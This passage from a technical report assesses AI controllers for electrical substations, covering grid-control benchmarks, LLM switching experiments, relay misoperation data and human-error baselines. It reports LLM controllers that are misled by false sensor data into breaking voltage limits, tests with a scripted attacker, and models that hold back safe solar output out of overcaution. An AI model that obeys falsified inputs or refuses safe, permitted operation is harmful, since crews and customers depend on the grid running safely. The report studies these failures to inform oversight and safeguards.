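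This is a common-cause failure, and it accounts for 99% of the remaining risk. Making the interlock ten times more reliable would reduce the total risk by less than 1%. A second position sensor with its own contact and wiring would reduce it much more. If that sensor missed only one false reading in 100, the common-cause part would fall to 10⁻⁷ and the total to about 2 × 10⁻⁷. A voltage detector protects the crew in the same way, because it does not depend on the stuck contact.

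The 1% figure is an assumption, and Xia's results suggest that the true figure could be much higher during an attack. With false data from the solar units, the checking program missed 95% of the unsafe requests instead of 3%. Two barriers could also fail together for reasons unrelated to sensors, such as an outdated drawing, a dead station battery, a supplier's faulty update or an engineer who configured both the interlock and the monitor.

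Operating records could hardly show that the shared fraction is small enough to ignore. The common-cause part would be no larger than the independent part only if shared causes accounted for at most one unsafe command in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence would require about 30,000 unsafe commands, none with a shared cause, which would take 60 years at the fleet's rate of 500 a year. Engineers would have to look for shared causes directly, by tracing the information behind each barrier back to the contact on the switch and to the person who last corrected the drawing.

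## Results from simulation and laboratory trials

Monitors and fallbacks limit the harm a bad AI controller can do, but experiments are needed to measure how good the controller is. The experiments closest to substation control have mostly been run in simulators, and most report average performance. A safety case also needs information on how often the controller issued unsafe or invalid commands, whether fixed rules filtered its commands, and how it handled faults, bad data and attacks that it had not met in training.

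### Competitions to run a simulated grid

When a line is overloaded, operators can pay power stations to change their output, or they can change how the grid is connected, which costs almost nothing. For example, they can split a substation, leaving some circuits on one busbar and the rest on another, so that power takes a different route. The number of possible arrangements makes this difficult. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) quotes a formula that gives 55 useful arrangements for a substation with two busbars and seven connections, and the largest substations in its test grids have more than 65,000.

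RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 to find out whether AI could help run a grid (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Entrants used RTE's open-source simulator, Grid2Op, which advances in five-minute steps. At each step the AI program, or agent, receives the state of the grid and may change a connection or a generator's output. Grid2Op then calculates the new power flows. It limits how much each line can carry and how often the agent can act on the same line. The run ends if the grid can no longer meet demand or part of it is cut off. Most agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions many times and adjusts to raise a score.

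The competitions ran until 2023, and fixed rules were important from the start. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) reports that the 2019 winner acted only when a line's loading passed a warning level, and that every later solution copied this rule. Early entrants also simulated their most promising actions before choosing one. Programs that used expert rules and brute-force search instead of reinforcement learning reached the top three several times.

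### Busbar results from 2025 and 2026

Zetto and colleagues compared several agents on the grid from the first competition, which has 14 substations and 20 lines. They kept a tenth of their 1,004 scenarios, each 28 days long, for testing. Their best agent adapts AlphaZero, the chess and Go program. Once a line reaches 98% of its limit, the agent simulates up to 250 possible continuations and looks for the one that keeps the grid running longest.

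| Controller | Average share of the 28 days survived |
|---|---|
| No action at all | 10.5% |
| Learned agent that adjusts generators | 20.7% |
| Learned agent that changes connections | 40.3% |
| The same, with training that starts on easier tasks | 51.2% |
| Learned agent with added hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero-style search | 98.4% |

A score of 98.4% can still include blackouts, because every run that ends early is a blackout. If three runs in 100 collapsed halfway through, the average would still be 98.5%, with a blackout about every two and a half years. The scores are also each agent's peak during training, averaged over four training runs for the best agents. A utility would have to pick a version without knowing whether it was the peak. During training the agent received no reward for an illegal action or a collapse, which discourages both, but a survival score doesn't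 measure how many illegal actions remained.

Marchesini and colleagues worked with the French, British and German grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz on a larger set of tests, with up to 118 substations. They added two rules from operators' practice, to do nothing unless the grid is in trouble and to return to the normal arrangement afterwards. The rules greatly improved every learning method they tried. This helps a safety case because engineers can inspect such rules, but it also means that much of the controllers' skill came from the rules rather than from learning.

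The way engineers describe the grid to the neural network also affects how well it performs. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026) varied only this description and kept the training, permitted actions and test scenarios the same. Survival changed materially, and a compact map of substations did better than more detailed electrical maps. The safety case would therefore need new tests after such a change, even if a developer considered it minor.

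Grid2Op can simulate unexpected faults with an "opponent" that disconnects lines. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), agents lasted an average of 94.8% of the run with no outages, 97.7% with up to two a day and 90.3% with up to four. Two outages a day are unlikely to make a grid safer, so differences of about three points may be mostly noise. Training with outages may help. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control* (2025), agents trained against the opponent earned lower rewards, but their results varied less between training runs.

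The opponent takes lines out of service but does not falsify the measurements that the agent receives, so none of these scores measures how the agent performs when those measurements are false.

### Emergency control

After a fault, thousands of air-conditioner motors may stall and draw so much current that the voltage stays low for many seconds. Conventional load shedding waits until the voltage has been below a set level for a set time, then disconnects a fixed block of customers. A learned controller would instead measure the voltages and decide, perhaps ten times a second, which customers to disconnect and how many, in the hope of disconnecting fewer. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists a project called HADREC that applied deep reinforcement learning to real-time emergency control.

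The scoring used in training determines how much risk such a controller accepts. Suppose it loses one point for each megawatt disconnected and 500 points for a voltage collapse. If disconnecting 10 MW would remove a 1% chance of collapse, the controller loses ten points by acting and an average of five by waiting, so one that has learned its task perfectly will wait. An engineer reviewing the safety case should therefore ask for the scoring rule as well as the test results, and check that the fixed limits on the controller's authority cover load shedding.

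Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, tested a slower kind of emergency decision. When dry, windy weather raises the risk of wildfire, utilities sometimes switch lines off in advance. The remaining lines may then overload, and switching off up to three more can redirect the power so that fewer customers lose supply. A conventional optimisation program can find the best lines to switch off, but it can take too long when time is short.

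Chehade and Zhu used that program to produce example answers and trained a small OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to imitate them. They divided 200 scenarios on a simulated grid with 118 buses and 186 lines between training and testing. A second round of training taught the model to prefer plans with better voltages. They then checked each plan with a full power-flow calculation. Without the extra training, the calculation found no solution for the model's plans in half of the scenarios. After training, this failure rate fell to single digits. Such a failure often means that the grid could not run in that arrangement, but it sometimes results from the calculation method.

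A much simpler neural network, trained on the same answers, failed least often. Its plans were usually cheap, but a few were very expensive. A small network is also far easier to analyse mathematically, so a utility has little reason, based on this comparison, to choose a language model for this task.

Fixed rules rejected any plan that was in the wrong format, named a line already out of service or opened too many lines. If every candidate plan failed the checks, the system did nothing. These rules don't test whether the grid can run under the plan, so an operator-free system would have to require the full power-flow calculation. The experiment could not test the effect of bad load readings, because the description given to the language model listed lines and their status but left out the numerical data.

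### Learned fault detection and relaying

A learned relay would use a neural network to decide whether a pattern of voltages and currents indicates a fault on its own line. Its developers can simulate thousands of faults, varying their position, type and resistance to earth, and count the relay's errors. *Artificial intelligence-driven protocol for secure and standardized maneuver control in electrical substations* (Campos, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier programs that classified grid disturbances with over 98% accuracy.

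A single accuracy figure for a relay doesn't distinguish between tripping when it shouldn't and failing to trip when it should. Suppose a line has two faults a year and 200 other disturbances, such as faults on neighbouring lines and large motors starting. A relay that responds correctly to 98% of each would miss one fault in 25 years, which may be tolerable with backup protection. But it would also trip a healthy line four times a year, so two-thirds of its trips would be wrong. To reduce false trips to one every five years, the relay could trip wrongly in only one of every 1,000 disturbances.

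Engineers can trade false trips against missed faults by combining the learned relay with a conventional one. If both relays must agree before the breaker opens, false trips become rarer and missed faults more common. If either relay can open the breaker, the reverse happens. The designer therefore has to know both error rates and whether the two relays make mistakes on the same events.

The hardest test is a fault unlike those in training. Solar farms and batteries connect to the grid through electronics that limit their current, so a short circuit near them may draw little more current than ordinary load. A neural network trained on faults fed by large rotating generators might mistake such a fault for high demand. False measurements could also mislead it, and a relay has only milliseconds to check them against other data.

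A utility can avoid this problem by keeping conventional relays beneath the AI controller, since the rest of the safety case depends on them.

### Automated switching at the Federal University of Goiás

Campos and colleagues, at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil and partner institutions, came closest to operators' ordinary work. They built a system for planned switching and modelled three 525 kV substations in which the transmission company TAESA has equipment. An operator performs the switching on a diagram, and the program turns it into a written sequence that includes the requests for permission that other companies need. To return the equipment to service, the program reverses the sequence. Switching out the line between the Londrina and Assis substations took 20 steps, from the first request at 07:02 to the last breaker at 07:40.

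Fixed interlock logic checks every command. For example, it blocks an isolating disconnector from operating unless the adjacent breaker is open or the equipment is dead. An operator confirms the commands and can override the AI at any point. The AI is a small neural network, not a language-model agent, and it doesn't choose the switching steps. It reads the log three entries at a time and labels each group as correct or an error.

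In the test, the network missed 60 of 322 errors (19%) and raised false alarms on 50 of 322 correct groups (16%). According to Campos and colleagues, the missed errors were often entries whose standard wording concealed an abnormal change of state or a breach of an interlock rule. Those are the errors most likely to hurt somebody. The false alarms tended to come from quick but valid switching, which is common in an emergency.

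Half of the test groups contained errors, but a real log would contain far fewer. If one group in 1,000 contained errors, only about one alarm in 190 would be correct.

Several features of the test probably make the network look better than it is. The team generated the 108 log files with its simulator, 54 with errors and 54 without, although the abstract describes them as real. It then cut them into overlapping groups and added synthetic examples to balance the two classes. If overlapping groups from one file ended up in both training and testing, the test was easier than a new job would be. The network also received "pre-classified error labels" as an input, so some of the answers may have come from rules written beforehand. A further check on 17 files held back from training compared only the totals in each class, so a missed error and a false alarm could cancel out.

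The 42.7% cut in response time reported in the abstract is a fall from 1.80 to 1.03 seconds per decision. That saves less than a second, whereas in one of the team's examples another company took 17 minutes to confirm that it had isolated its equipment. The more useful saving is in preparation, which took up to 30 minutes, including the operator's review, compared with the two hours or more that the team cites for conventional methods.

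The team also tested the system with delayed signals. If a switch's status stopped updating, the program relied on the last known position for up to 2.5 seconds and then blocked the sequence. If it lost a key database, it stopped and raised an alert. Stopping is sensible during planned work with an operator present. The 2.5-second limit needs more thought, because another command could start moving a switch in that time. For jobs unlike those in the records, the automatically generated instructions could be incomplete, and the team relied on the operator's final review to add what was missing.

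### Language models and commands that depend on the state of the equipment

The command "Close earth switch E1" is correct when the disconnectors beside the switch are open and disastrous when they are closed, so a checker that reads only the command cannot be right in both cases. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (2026) tests models on the same command in different states, using a filling station, a mixing tank and a machine with a safety door. In the machine example, the command sets the speed to 100 revolutions per minute. The rule allows this when the light curtain, a beam that detects a person reaching in, is clear, and forbids it when the beam is interrupted. A model scores only if it answers correctly in both states, so one that always refuses scores nothing. Utilities could write such pairs for every interlock rule at a substation, which would be a much better test than a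 list of obviously bad commands.

Language models have handled false data better than one might expect, but not reliably. In Xia's solar experiments, wrong records of which phase a unit was on led Claude Haiku 5.5 to break the voltage limit on four of 23 unsafe requests. Sonnet 5.5 did so on one and Opus 5.5 on none. Even when nothing was wrong, the models released only 68% to 76% of the solar power they safely could have. With nobody to overrule it, a controller this cautious could be slow to restore power after a fault.

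Rafy set the scripted attacker to propose unsafe actions 84% of the time, so the share of unsafe proposals in those trials reflects that setting, not how easily a real language model can be misled.

A language model can also help without issuing live commands. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) describes a design in which a language model reviews a learned agent's poor past decisions during training and proposes safer ones. Engineers could then freeze and test the smaller agent. No language model in these experiments carried out a complete switching job with breakers, disconnectors, earth switches and a work permit.

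### Hardware-in-the-loop testing

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real control equipment to a simulated grid. Engineers model the substation and the nearby network on a real-time simulator, a computer fast enough to calculate one second of grid behaviour in one second. It typically updates the voltages and currents about every 50 microseconds. Amplifiers then turn the calculated values into real voltages and currents of the size a relay receives from its sensors.

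The relays, the interlock device and the communication equipment are the same models that the substation uses, and the AI controller connects to them as it would in service. Its command to open a breaker passes through the communication equipment and the interlock, and a real contact closes. The simulator detects the contact closing, opens the simulated breaker and recalculates the state of the grid. The relays and the AI controller then receive the new values.

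Engineers usually start with an ordinary job and check that every device responds as expected. They then introduce faults, such as short-circuiting the simulated busbar halfway through a sequence, making a breaker's position contact stick, delaying a message by two seconds, cutting the link to the control centre, or disconnecting the direct-current supply that trips the breakers. They can also swap two labels in the SCADA database to see whether anything stops the controller from opening the wrong transformer's breaker.

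The main advantage of a test rig over pure simulation is realistic timing and real device software. A simulation may treat a command as instant, while on the rig a disconnector can take ten seconds to move and a busy device can process two messages in the wrong order. The race between an earth switch and a disconnector could appear on a rig even if nobody had thought to include it in a simulation.

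The rig runs in real time. Demonstrating SIL 3 would take about 340,000 clean switching sequences, and if each lasted 38 minutes, like the Londrina–Assis job, one rig would need about 25 years. Utilities therefore have to run most of the tests in faster software and use the rig for selected cases. The rig also repeats any mistake in the drawings used to build it, and it doesn't reproduce ice, rust or a crew leader's fatigue. Rafy, Zetto and colleagues, and Chehade and Zhu all worked entirely in software, and Rafy names hardware-in-the-loop testing as a next step.

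### From the simulator to the substation

Grid2Op models a substation as two internal busbars and the circuits attached to them. *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that substations there "have no other role than controlling their internal connections". A controller in Grid2Op can move a circuit from one busbar to the other in a single action. At a common type of real substation, it would first have to close the coupler, the breaker that joins the two busbars. It would then close the circuit's disconnector to the second busbar, confirm that it had closed fully, and open the disconnector to the first. That last disconnector carries current as it opens, which is safe only because the closed coupler gives the current another path. If the coupler trips at the wrong moment, the disconnector has to break the load current and draws an arc. A survival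 score covers none of these steps, and the simulator does not model injuries to crews.

Grid2Op also simplifies protection. Each step lasts five minutes, while a relay may clear a fault in 80 milliseconds. Within one step, a breaker could stick, a neighbouring breaker could open in its place and a whole busbar could be lost. An agent trained there cannot learn what a substation looks like after its protection has partly failed.

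Simulated outages are also simpler than real ones. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), a simulated opponent disconnects a line chosen at random from a preset list and waits before disconnecting another, and the line returns to service automatically. A storm can take out several lines in an hour, and a line with a broken conductor stays out until a crew repairs it. Adding storms to the simulator would help, but only with the kinds of storm its designers anticipated. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that some of operators' most important tasks are so rare that a person may never perform them in a career. Few records of those tasks exist for training an AI model or checking whether a simulation of them is realistic.

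The agents usually receive correct measurements. Zetto and colleagues found that their agent learned fastest and most stably when they gave it only the loading of each line, and they suggest that extra data distracted it. But operators in a real control centre use that extra data to catch faulty sensors. An agent that receives only line loadings has very little other data to help it detect a wrong reading. Developers can test for this by corrupting one reading at a time and counting the unsafe actions that follow.

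The most serious weakness is that agents are often trained and tested in the same simulator. The AlphaZero-style agent plans its moves by simulating them in the environment used to score it, so its predictions are better than any real controller's would be. The graph-enhanced agents were evaluated on their training scenarios as well as on new ones. Rafy's check was perfect only when it used the same grid model as the evaluation. The line ratings in that model were calculated from each line's normal flow, because the standard test grid has no suitable ratings.

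Chehade and Zhu avoided part of this problem by training their model on a simplified calculation that ignores voltage, then checking its plans with a fuller one. A stronger test would use a second simulator, built by a separate team that inspected the site instead of relying on the same drawings.

Marchesini and colleagues also note that it is uncertain how often real switches can operate without wearing out. Agents that face little penalty for switching may do it far more often than operators do. A disconnector that has moved twice a year for decades might stick once an agent starts moving it daily, and the safety case would then rely on failure rates measured under less frequent use.

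A utility can measure some of the gap between a simulator and a real substation before it involves any AI. It could run the two side by side for a year and record how often and by how much the predicted flows, switch positions and timings differ from the real ones. Engineers could then add errors of that size to the simulated tests. If the AI controller then issued many more unsafe commands, its earlier scores would have depended on the simulator leaving out those errors.

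## The service record of existing automation

Simulated tests leave out whatever their designers did not think of. The automatic equipment already in service has operated through real storms and wiring mistakes, and utilities have counted many of its errors. Their records are detailed for protective relays, much less detailed for other automation, and least detailed for planned switching by people, which is the work an AI controller would take over.

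### Substations without resident staff

Early substations had operators on every shift, who read the meters, kept a log and moved switches when a dispatcher telephoned. Remote control over telephone wires began to replace these on-site operators between the world wars, and from the 1960s computer-based SCADA let operators in one control centre watch dozens of sites.

Thailand now has 467 unattended substations. An unmanned substation in Iloilo, in the Philippines, still has guards because remote control does little to prevent theft or trespass. Sites like these are good evidence that the equipment can run for long periods without operators on site, but not that it can run without an operator's judgement.

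Unattended sites depend on the control centre's computers, which also fail. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counted 42 significant failures in 2024 of energy management systems, the control-room software that includes SCADA and the programs that analyse its data. In 27 of them, a control centre completely lost the ability to monitor or control its grid. Some failures had mundane causes, such as an expired licence for the link between two control centres, or a wrong time setting after somebody replaced a failed GPS clock. Over 2020–2024, the average failure lasted 77 minutes and the systems were available 99.992% of the time, or all but about 42 minutes a year.

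The 2024 failures caused no loss of customer load, generation or transmission lines. That is a good record, but on most days an hour without remote switching does little harm, and people can drive to the important sites. The situation would be worse if an AI controller lost its link while a crew was working on a transformer and the crew had nobody to telephone.

Measurements also go missing without any such failure. Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, reports in its *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) telemetry availability of about 96% overall and 92.4% for the points that matter most for estimating the state of the grid. An AI controller would have to work with gaps like these every day.

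Some faults cannot be identified without a site visit. Engineers from the relay maker SEL and the energy company MATEP described one in *2026 RF Protection Workshop Presentations* (2026), published by ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in the Great Lakes and Mid-Atlantic states. A relay tripped a transformer whose tap changer had undergone maintenance a year earlier. The system operator learned only that the relay had measured a difference between the currents entering and leaving the transformer. People on site found oil around the tap changer, drained its tank and discovered burnt contacts, damaged insulation and carbonised oil. A controller that treated the trip as a false alarm and switched the transformer back on could have made the damage much worse.

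ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) describes a common tendency to re-energise equipment quickly after protection acts, without thorough diagnosis, and says this can lead to the same relay misoperating again.

### What counts as a misoperation

NERC calls it a misoperation when the protection on a piece of equipment does not perform as intended. *Investigation of Misoperations on the North American BPS* (Sticht, 2021) reproduces the official definition, which covers protection that fails to trip, trips so slowly that the protection on neighbouring equipment also has to act, or trips when it shouldn't. Each of these can happen with or without a short circuit.

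The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the number of protection operations. NERC's *MIDAS In Depth Training* (2021), a guide for the utilities that report the data, counts correct trips, unintended trips and failures to operate as operations, and covers only the transmission grid. If lightning strikes line A, A's protection trips it correctly, and the protection on healthy line B also trips, the incident counts as two operations and one misoperation, a rate of 50%.

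The denominator of the misoperation rate leaves out the times a relay correctly did nothing. A relay may ride through hundreds of distant faults and motor starts in a year without tripping, and none of them lowers its rate. A 5% misoperation rate therefore means that protection made an error in about one in 20 of the cases where it acted or should have acted, not in 5% of all situations. If developers of an AI controller reported the share of all its decisions that were correct, including the thousands of times it rightly left everything alone, the figure would look far better but would not be comparable with the misoperation rate.

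The numerator, the count of misoperations, is also incomplete. NERC treats all the protection on a line or transformer as one unit, so it records no misoperation if one of two relays is dead and the other clears the fault. A relay that misoperates several times within 24 hours counts once, because the aim is to find flawed relays, not to count outages. The count omits trips that staff cause while working on site. NERC's *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction*, the reliability standard behind the count, also excludes remedial action schemes.

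The dead relay is the most worrying of these omissions because it is the sort of hidden failure that does harm later. WECC, the reliability body for western North America, advises owners in its *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) to check both sets of relays after every operation, even a successful one.

### How often relays get it wrong

NERC counted 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations across North America in 2024, a rate of 5.6%, compared with 6.4% in 2020 and 6.7% in 2021. The rate varies a good deal by region.

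| Region | Operations, 2024 | Misoperations, 2024 | Rate | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwest and central Canada | 3,107 | 191 | 6.1% | Similar rate projected for 2025 |
| Northeast and eastern Canada | 1,559 | 191 | 12.3% | |
| Great Lakes and Mid-Atlantic | 1,843 | 134 | 7.3% | More misoperations in 2025 |
| Southeast | 5,703 | 250 | 4.4% | |
| Texas | 2,460 | 106 | 4.3% | 6.0% in 2025 |
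| West | 4,698 | 213 | 4.5% | 4.3% in the last quarter of 2025 |

The Midwest projection comes from *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* by Bernhagen, a manager at the region's reliability body. The western figure comes from WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026), which reports 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations. The numbers shift a little as owners correct their reports. For example, Texas RE now gives 4.6% for 2024, while NERC's counts work out to 4.3%.

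The long-run trend in misoperations is mostly good. The Great Lakes region's misoperation rate was above 11% every year from 2016 to 2019, according to ReliabilityFirst, and its annual count fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. But weather accounts for part of any change. In the Northeast, operations fell from 1,752 in 2023 to 1,559 in 2024, which NERC attributes to milder weather, better control of trees near lines or newer equipment. If misoperations had stayed at 145, that drop alone would have raised the rate from 8.3% to 9.3%. Instead they rose to 191, partly because of flooding and partly because some equipment misoperated again before its owners had finished repairing it.

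A severe disturbance can also occur in a quarter with a low misoperation rate. WECC rated its misoperation indicator green for the last three months of 2025, when a disturbance in Wyoming and South Dakota pushed its measure of event severity to the highest point on a five-year chart. Faults that protection handles correctly seldom become events that need analysis, and NERC found misoperations in 34 of the 60 significant transmission events it analysed for 2024 and in 46 of 70 for 2023.

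### Errors that people build in

Of the 53 western misoperations at the end of 2025, 17 came from incorrect settings, 11 from failed relays and 10 from as-left errors, which are mistakes that staff leave in place when they finish work. Incorrect settings and as-left errors together account for just over half.

WECC sorted its misoperations the same way for the whole of 2024, but also counted mistakes in relay logic and scheme design as human errors. Human errors caused 57% of that year's 214 misoperations, and failed components caused 32%. In the Great Lakes region over five years, human errors caused 39% and equipment failures 44%. In Sticht's breakdown for the continent in 2016–2020, the four human categories account for about 42%. So people caused between two-fifths and three-fifths of the errors of automatic protection, through mistakes made days or years before the relay acted.

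A technician makes an as-left error by, for example, leaving a test switch open, entering settings in the wrong relay, or forgetting to remove a shorting screw from a current sensor's terminals, which keeps the relay from measuring the true current. In the West, wiring mistakes were the largest group of as-left errors every year from 2020 to 2024. Hurry makes as-left errors more likely. Wernette, in *MRO Publishes Updated White Papers on Protection System Misoperations*, summarises the findings of Midwestern relay engineers, who warn that compressed construction schedules leave too little time to test a scheme before it enters service.

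Settings errors have increased in some places even as the total falls. In the West they rose from 55 in 2023 to 88 in 2024, an increase of 60%. WECC suggests that part of the reason may be new microprocessor relays, which are configured in unfamiliar ways, and the loss of experienced engineers. All 104 settings, logic and design errors in 2024 were in microprocessor relays, though nearly all new installations use them. ReliabilityFirst also reports settings errors rising since 2023. The evidence from Texas is less clear, because Texas RE describes settings errors as flat or stable in one chapter and includes them in an increase in another.

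Removing operators from the control room would not prevent this kind of error, because someone would still have to configure the AI controller's limits, its list of permitted devices and the database that identifies each switch. The relay record suggests that such work regularly goes wrong, even though the industry has done it for a century, and that the errors stay hidden until a fault or a switching job exposes them.

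### Why a failure to trip matters more

Needless trips made up 95.5% of the misoperations in Sticht's data, failures to trip 3.1% and slow trips 1.4%. This imbalance is partly deliberate. WECC notes that when engineers cannot have both, they generally favour dependability (tripping when required) over security (not tripping needlessly), since the grid can normally spare one healthy line. If protection fails to trip, the short circuit continues until more distant relays disconnect it, which takes more equipment out of service and exposes transformers with long replacement times to very high current.

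NERC scores misoperations by their likely impact, on a scale from about 0.3 to 1. Human error caused the highest-scoring western misoperation from 2020 to 2024, a slow trip on a 345 kV transformer breaker with a wrong setting, which scored 0.87. It also caused a 2024 misoperation in the Great Lakes region that scored 0.94, when protection failed to trip a generator during a fault because workers had left the equipment in the wrong condition.

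The pattern is wider than those two cases. In the West in 2024, errors in settings, logic and design caused eight failures to trip or slow trips during faults. Failed relays and communication links caused none, and mostly led to unnecessary trips instead. The more dangerous errors were in the instructions, and an AI controller consists largely of instructions that nobody can read.

At the end of 2025, six of the 53 western misoperations were failures to trip or slow trips during a fault. That is about 11%, compared with the usual 4% or 5%, and WECC intends to investigate. Excluding the 47 needless trips, protection should have acted 1,176 times, and it failed or was late roughly once in every 200. Because six is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 90 and one in 530. Applying Sticht's percentages to the 2024 total for all regions gives about one in 370.

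Lines and transformers in the West each needed their protection about 0.6 times on average in 2024, so the protection's failure rate can fairly be compared with the scale IEC 61508 uses for functions that act on demand. The rate falls in the SIL 2 band, between one failure in 100 demands and one in 1,000, two levels below the top. It counts slow trips as failures and ignores backup protection, which usually clears the fault in the end. Even so, it is sobering, because this layer is supposed to catch an AI controller's mistakes. The earlier fault-tree example assumed that an interlock would miss one unsafe command in 1,000, and protection fails a few times more often than that despite decades of refinement.

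### Remedial action schemes

A remedial action scheme is closer to an AI controller than a relay is, because it protects a whole region. For instance, it may disconnect a power station within a fraction of a second if two particular lines trip while a certain amount of power is flowing.

Anderson and LeReverend (1996) reported a joint IEEE and CIGRE survey of utilities' experience with special protection schemes. They warned that a scheme can cause a very serious and costly disturbance if it misses its trigger, or detects it but does not carry out the planned action. A useful survey therefore has to count correct operations, failures and needless operations separately, as NERC does for relays. But NERC's misoperation statistics exclude these schemes, and owners have probably replaced the equipment covered by the 1996 survey.

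Better counting would have limited value because each scheme is built for one place and many act very rarely. If a scheme acted twice a year for ten years without an error, the 3/n rule would show only that it fails less than 15% of the time. Pooling a hundred schemes would give a much more precise average, but a regulator deciding about one scheme wants that scheme's failure rate.

Regulators have relied on review of remedial action schemes. Two utility engineers, Henneberg and Erwin, describe the early American standards as disorganized in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*. The federal energy regulator called some of them "fill in the blank" standards, objected that they gave responsibilities to the wrong bodies, and ruled them unenforceable. NERC's *Special Protection Systems (SPS) and Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2013) assessed how practice varied between regions, and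 NERC later wrote a single standard. Under NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the owner must submit a scheme for review to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area, before putting the scheme into service, changing how it functions or retiring it.

The rule about functional changes would be hard to apply to an AI controller, because its owner could not list everything a new version does differently. The owner would have to either send every update to outside review, which would slow updates to the pace of the reviewers, or show that the function is the same, which is difficult.

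### Restoring supply on local feeders

Feeders are the lower-voltage lines that run from a substation through streets and villages. Many now have automatic switches that work around faults. Sensors along the feeder locate the fault by showing how far the fault current flowed. A program then opens the switches on either side of the damaged section. If a neighbouring feeder has spare capacity, the program closes a link to it to restore power to the healthy sections beyond the damage. The damaged section stays dead until a crew repairs it.

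Suppose a feeder has three sections of 1,000 customers each, and a fault in the last section cuts supply to all 3,000. Without automation, a crew needs an hour to reach the right switch and restore the first two sections, then two more hours to repair the third. The outage totals 300,000 customer-minutes. Automation restores the first 2,000 customers within a minute and reduces the total by 39%, to 182,000. Customers in the faulted section must still wait for the repair, which no switching program can shorten.

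Measured results are of similar size. Five American utilities reported to the Department of Energy on about a year of such operations in 2013 and 2014. Their best results were a 45% cut in the number of customers interrupted and a 51% cut in customer-minutes of interruption. Many utilities also leave interruptions of under five minutes out of their outage statistics, so a customer who loses power for one minute can be counted as never interrupted.

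These figures, such as Entergy Louisiana's 536 prevented outages, measure benefit. A safety case would need data on how often the automation closed onto a fallen wire or fed power towards a crew, which percentages of customer-minutes do not measure. Utilities manage the risk with fixed conditions, such as blocking automatic switching while people work on a feeder, but the block protects a crew only if somebody remembers to apply it.

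### Programmed switching and inspection robots

Some utilities already let a computer carry out a whole planned switching job. Engineers write and test the sequence of steps in advance, an operator selects it, and the system executes one step at a time, checking the equipment's position before going on. State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of China's network, uses this widely under the name "one-key sequential control". It confirms a disconnector's position by two indications from independent sources, such as the switch's own contacts and a separate sensor or camera. This catches the stuck-contact error that dominated the risk in the fault-tree example.

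State Grid uses many inspection robots. They follow set routes through a substation, read gauges with a camera and look for hot joints with an infrared sensor. Because they mostly observe, their errors are missed defects and false alarms, which endanger people only indirectly.

Most public information about either technology comes from State Grid, its suppliers and Chinese state media, and covers the number of sites and the hours of work saved. A company would naturally publish these figures, but they are weak evidence about safety. Figures on how many programmed sequences had run, how many stopped because two position signals disagreed, and how many moved the wrong switch would be far more useful.

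Programmed switching is nevertheless the best existing model for automating the operators' layer. The system carries out a plan that people have checked and can stop partway through, but it never writes a plan. The Brazilian system built by Campos and colleagues went slightly further by turning an operator's actions on a diagram into a written sequence. If an AI controller composed its own sequences, no engineer would check them beforehand, and much of the confidence in programmed switching comes from that check.

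### How often people make switching errors

Claiming that an AI controller is no worse than present operation requires a baseline, which is hard to find because utilities record the consequences of human error much better than its frequency. NERC tracks transmission outages that employees or contractors cause while operating, maintaining or assisting, as rates per circuit and per transformer. In 2024 the rate of automatic outages from these errors did not change significantly for circuits but rose for transformers, because a few errors each took out several transformers. One event involved six, whereas no event in the previous four years had involved more than two. People can therefore also cause several failures at once, though rarely on the scale that one model controlling 500 sites could.

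In Texas, outages from human error are falling slightly over the long term, and Texas RE attributes the recurring ones to inadequate procedures for checking errors. None of these figures can be converted to errors per switching job, because the data don't include the number of jobs. A utility could have a low rate per circuit because its operators are careful or because they rarely switch anything.

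The usual substitute is a handbook that Swain and Guttmann wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1983. They estimated that a person following a long written procedure with boxes to tick omits a given step about three times in 1,000, and that a person choosing from a crowded group of breakers distinguished only by their labels picks the wrong one about five times in 1,000. They also estimated that a person checking routine work against written materials misses roughly one error in ten. They based these figures largely on expert judgement about nuclear plants, and allowed for errors of a factor of three or more in either direction.

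At a rate of three omissions per 1,000 steps, a 20-step job like the one that took the Londrina–Assis line out of service has a 6% chance of at least one omission. A second person who catches nine in ten omissions lowers the chance of an uncaught one to about 0.6%, or one job in 170. The fleet in earlier examples carries out 50,000 jobs a year, of which about 300 would have an uncaught omission.

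Utilities do not injure 300 people a year this way. Most omitted steps are harmless, interlocks stop some of the others, and workers' voltage detectors catch more. The baseline therefore depends on whether errors are counted before or after these checks. Comparing an AI controller's raw commands with the accidents that remain after people, interlocks and voltage tests have intervened would be unfair to the controller. A supplier would be more tempted to make the opposite mistake of comparing the controller's commands after all those checks with a human's first attempt.

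A utility could build a proper baseline without any AI by counting its switching jobs by type and recording, for each, the errors that a colleague caught, the errors that an interlock blocked, and the errors that reached the equipment. The records would be most useful if they began well before anybody proposed replacing the operators, since people who know they are competing with a machine will probably be more careful than usual.

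### Lessons for an AI controller

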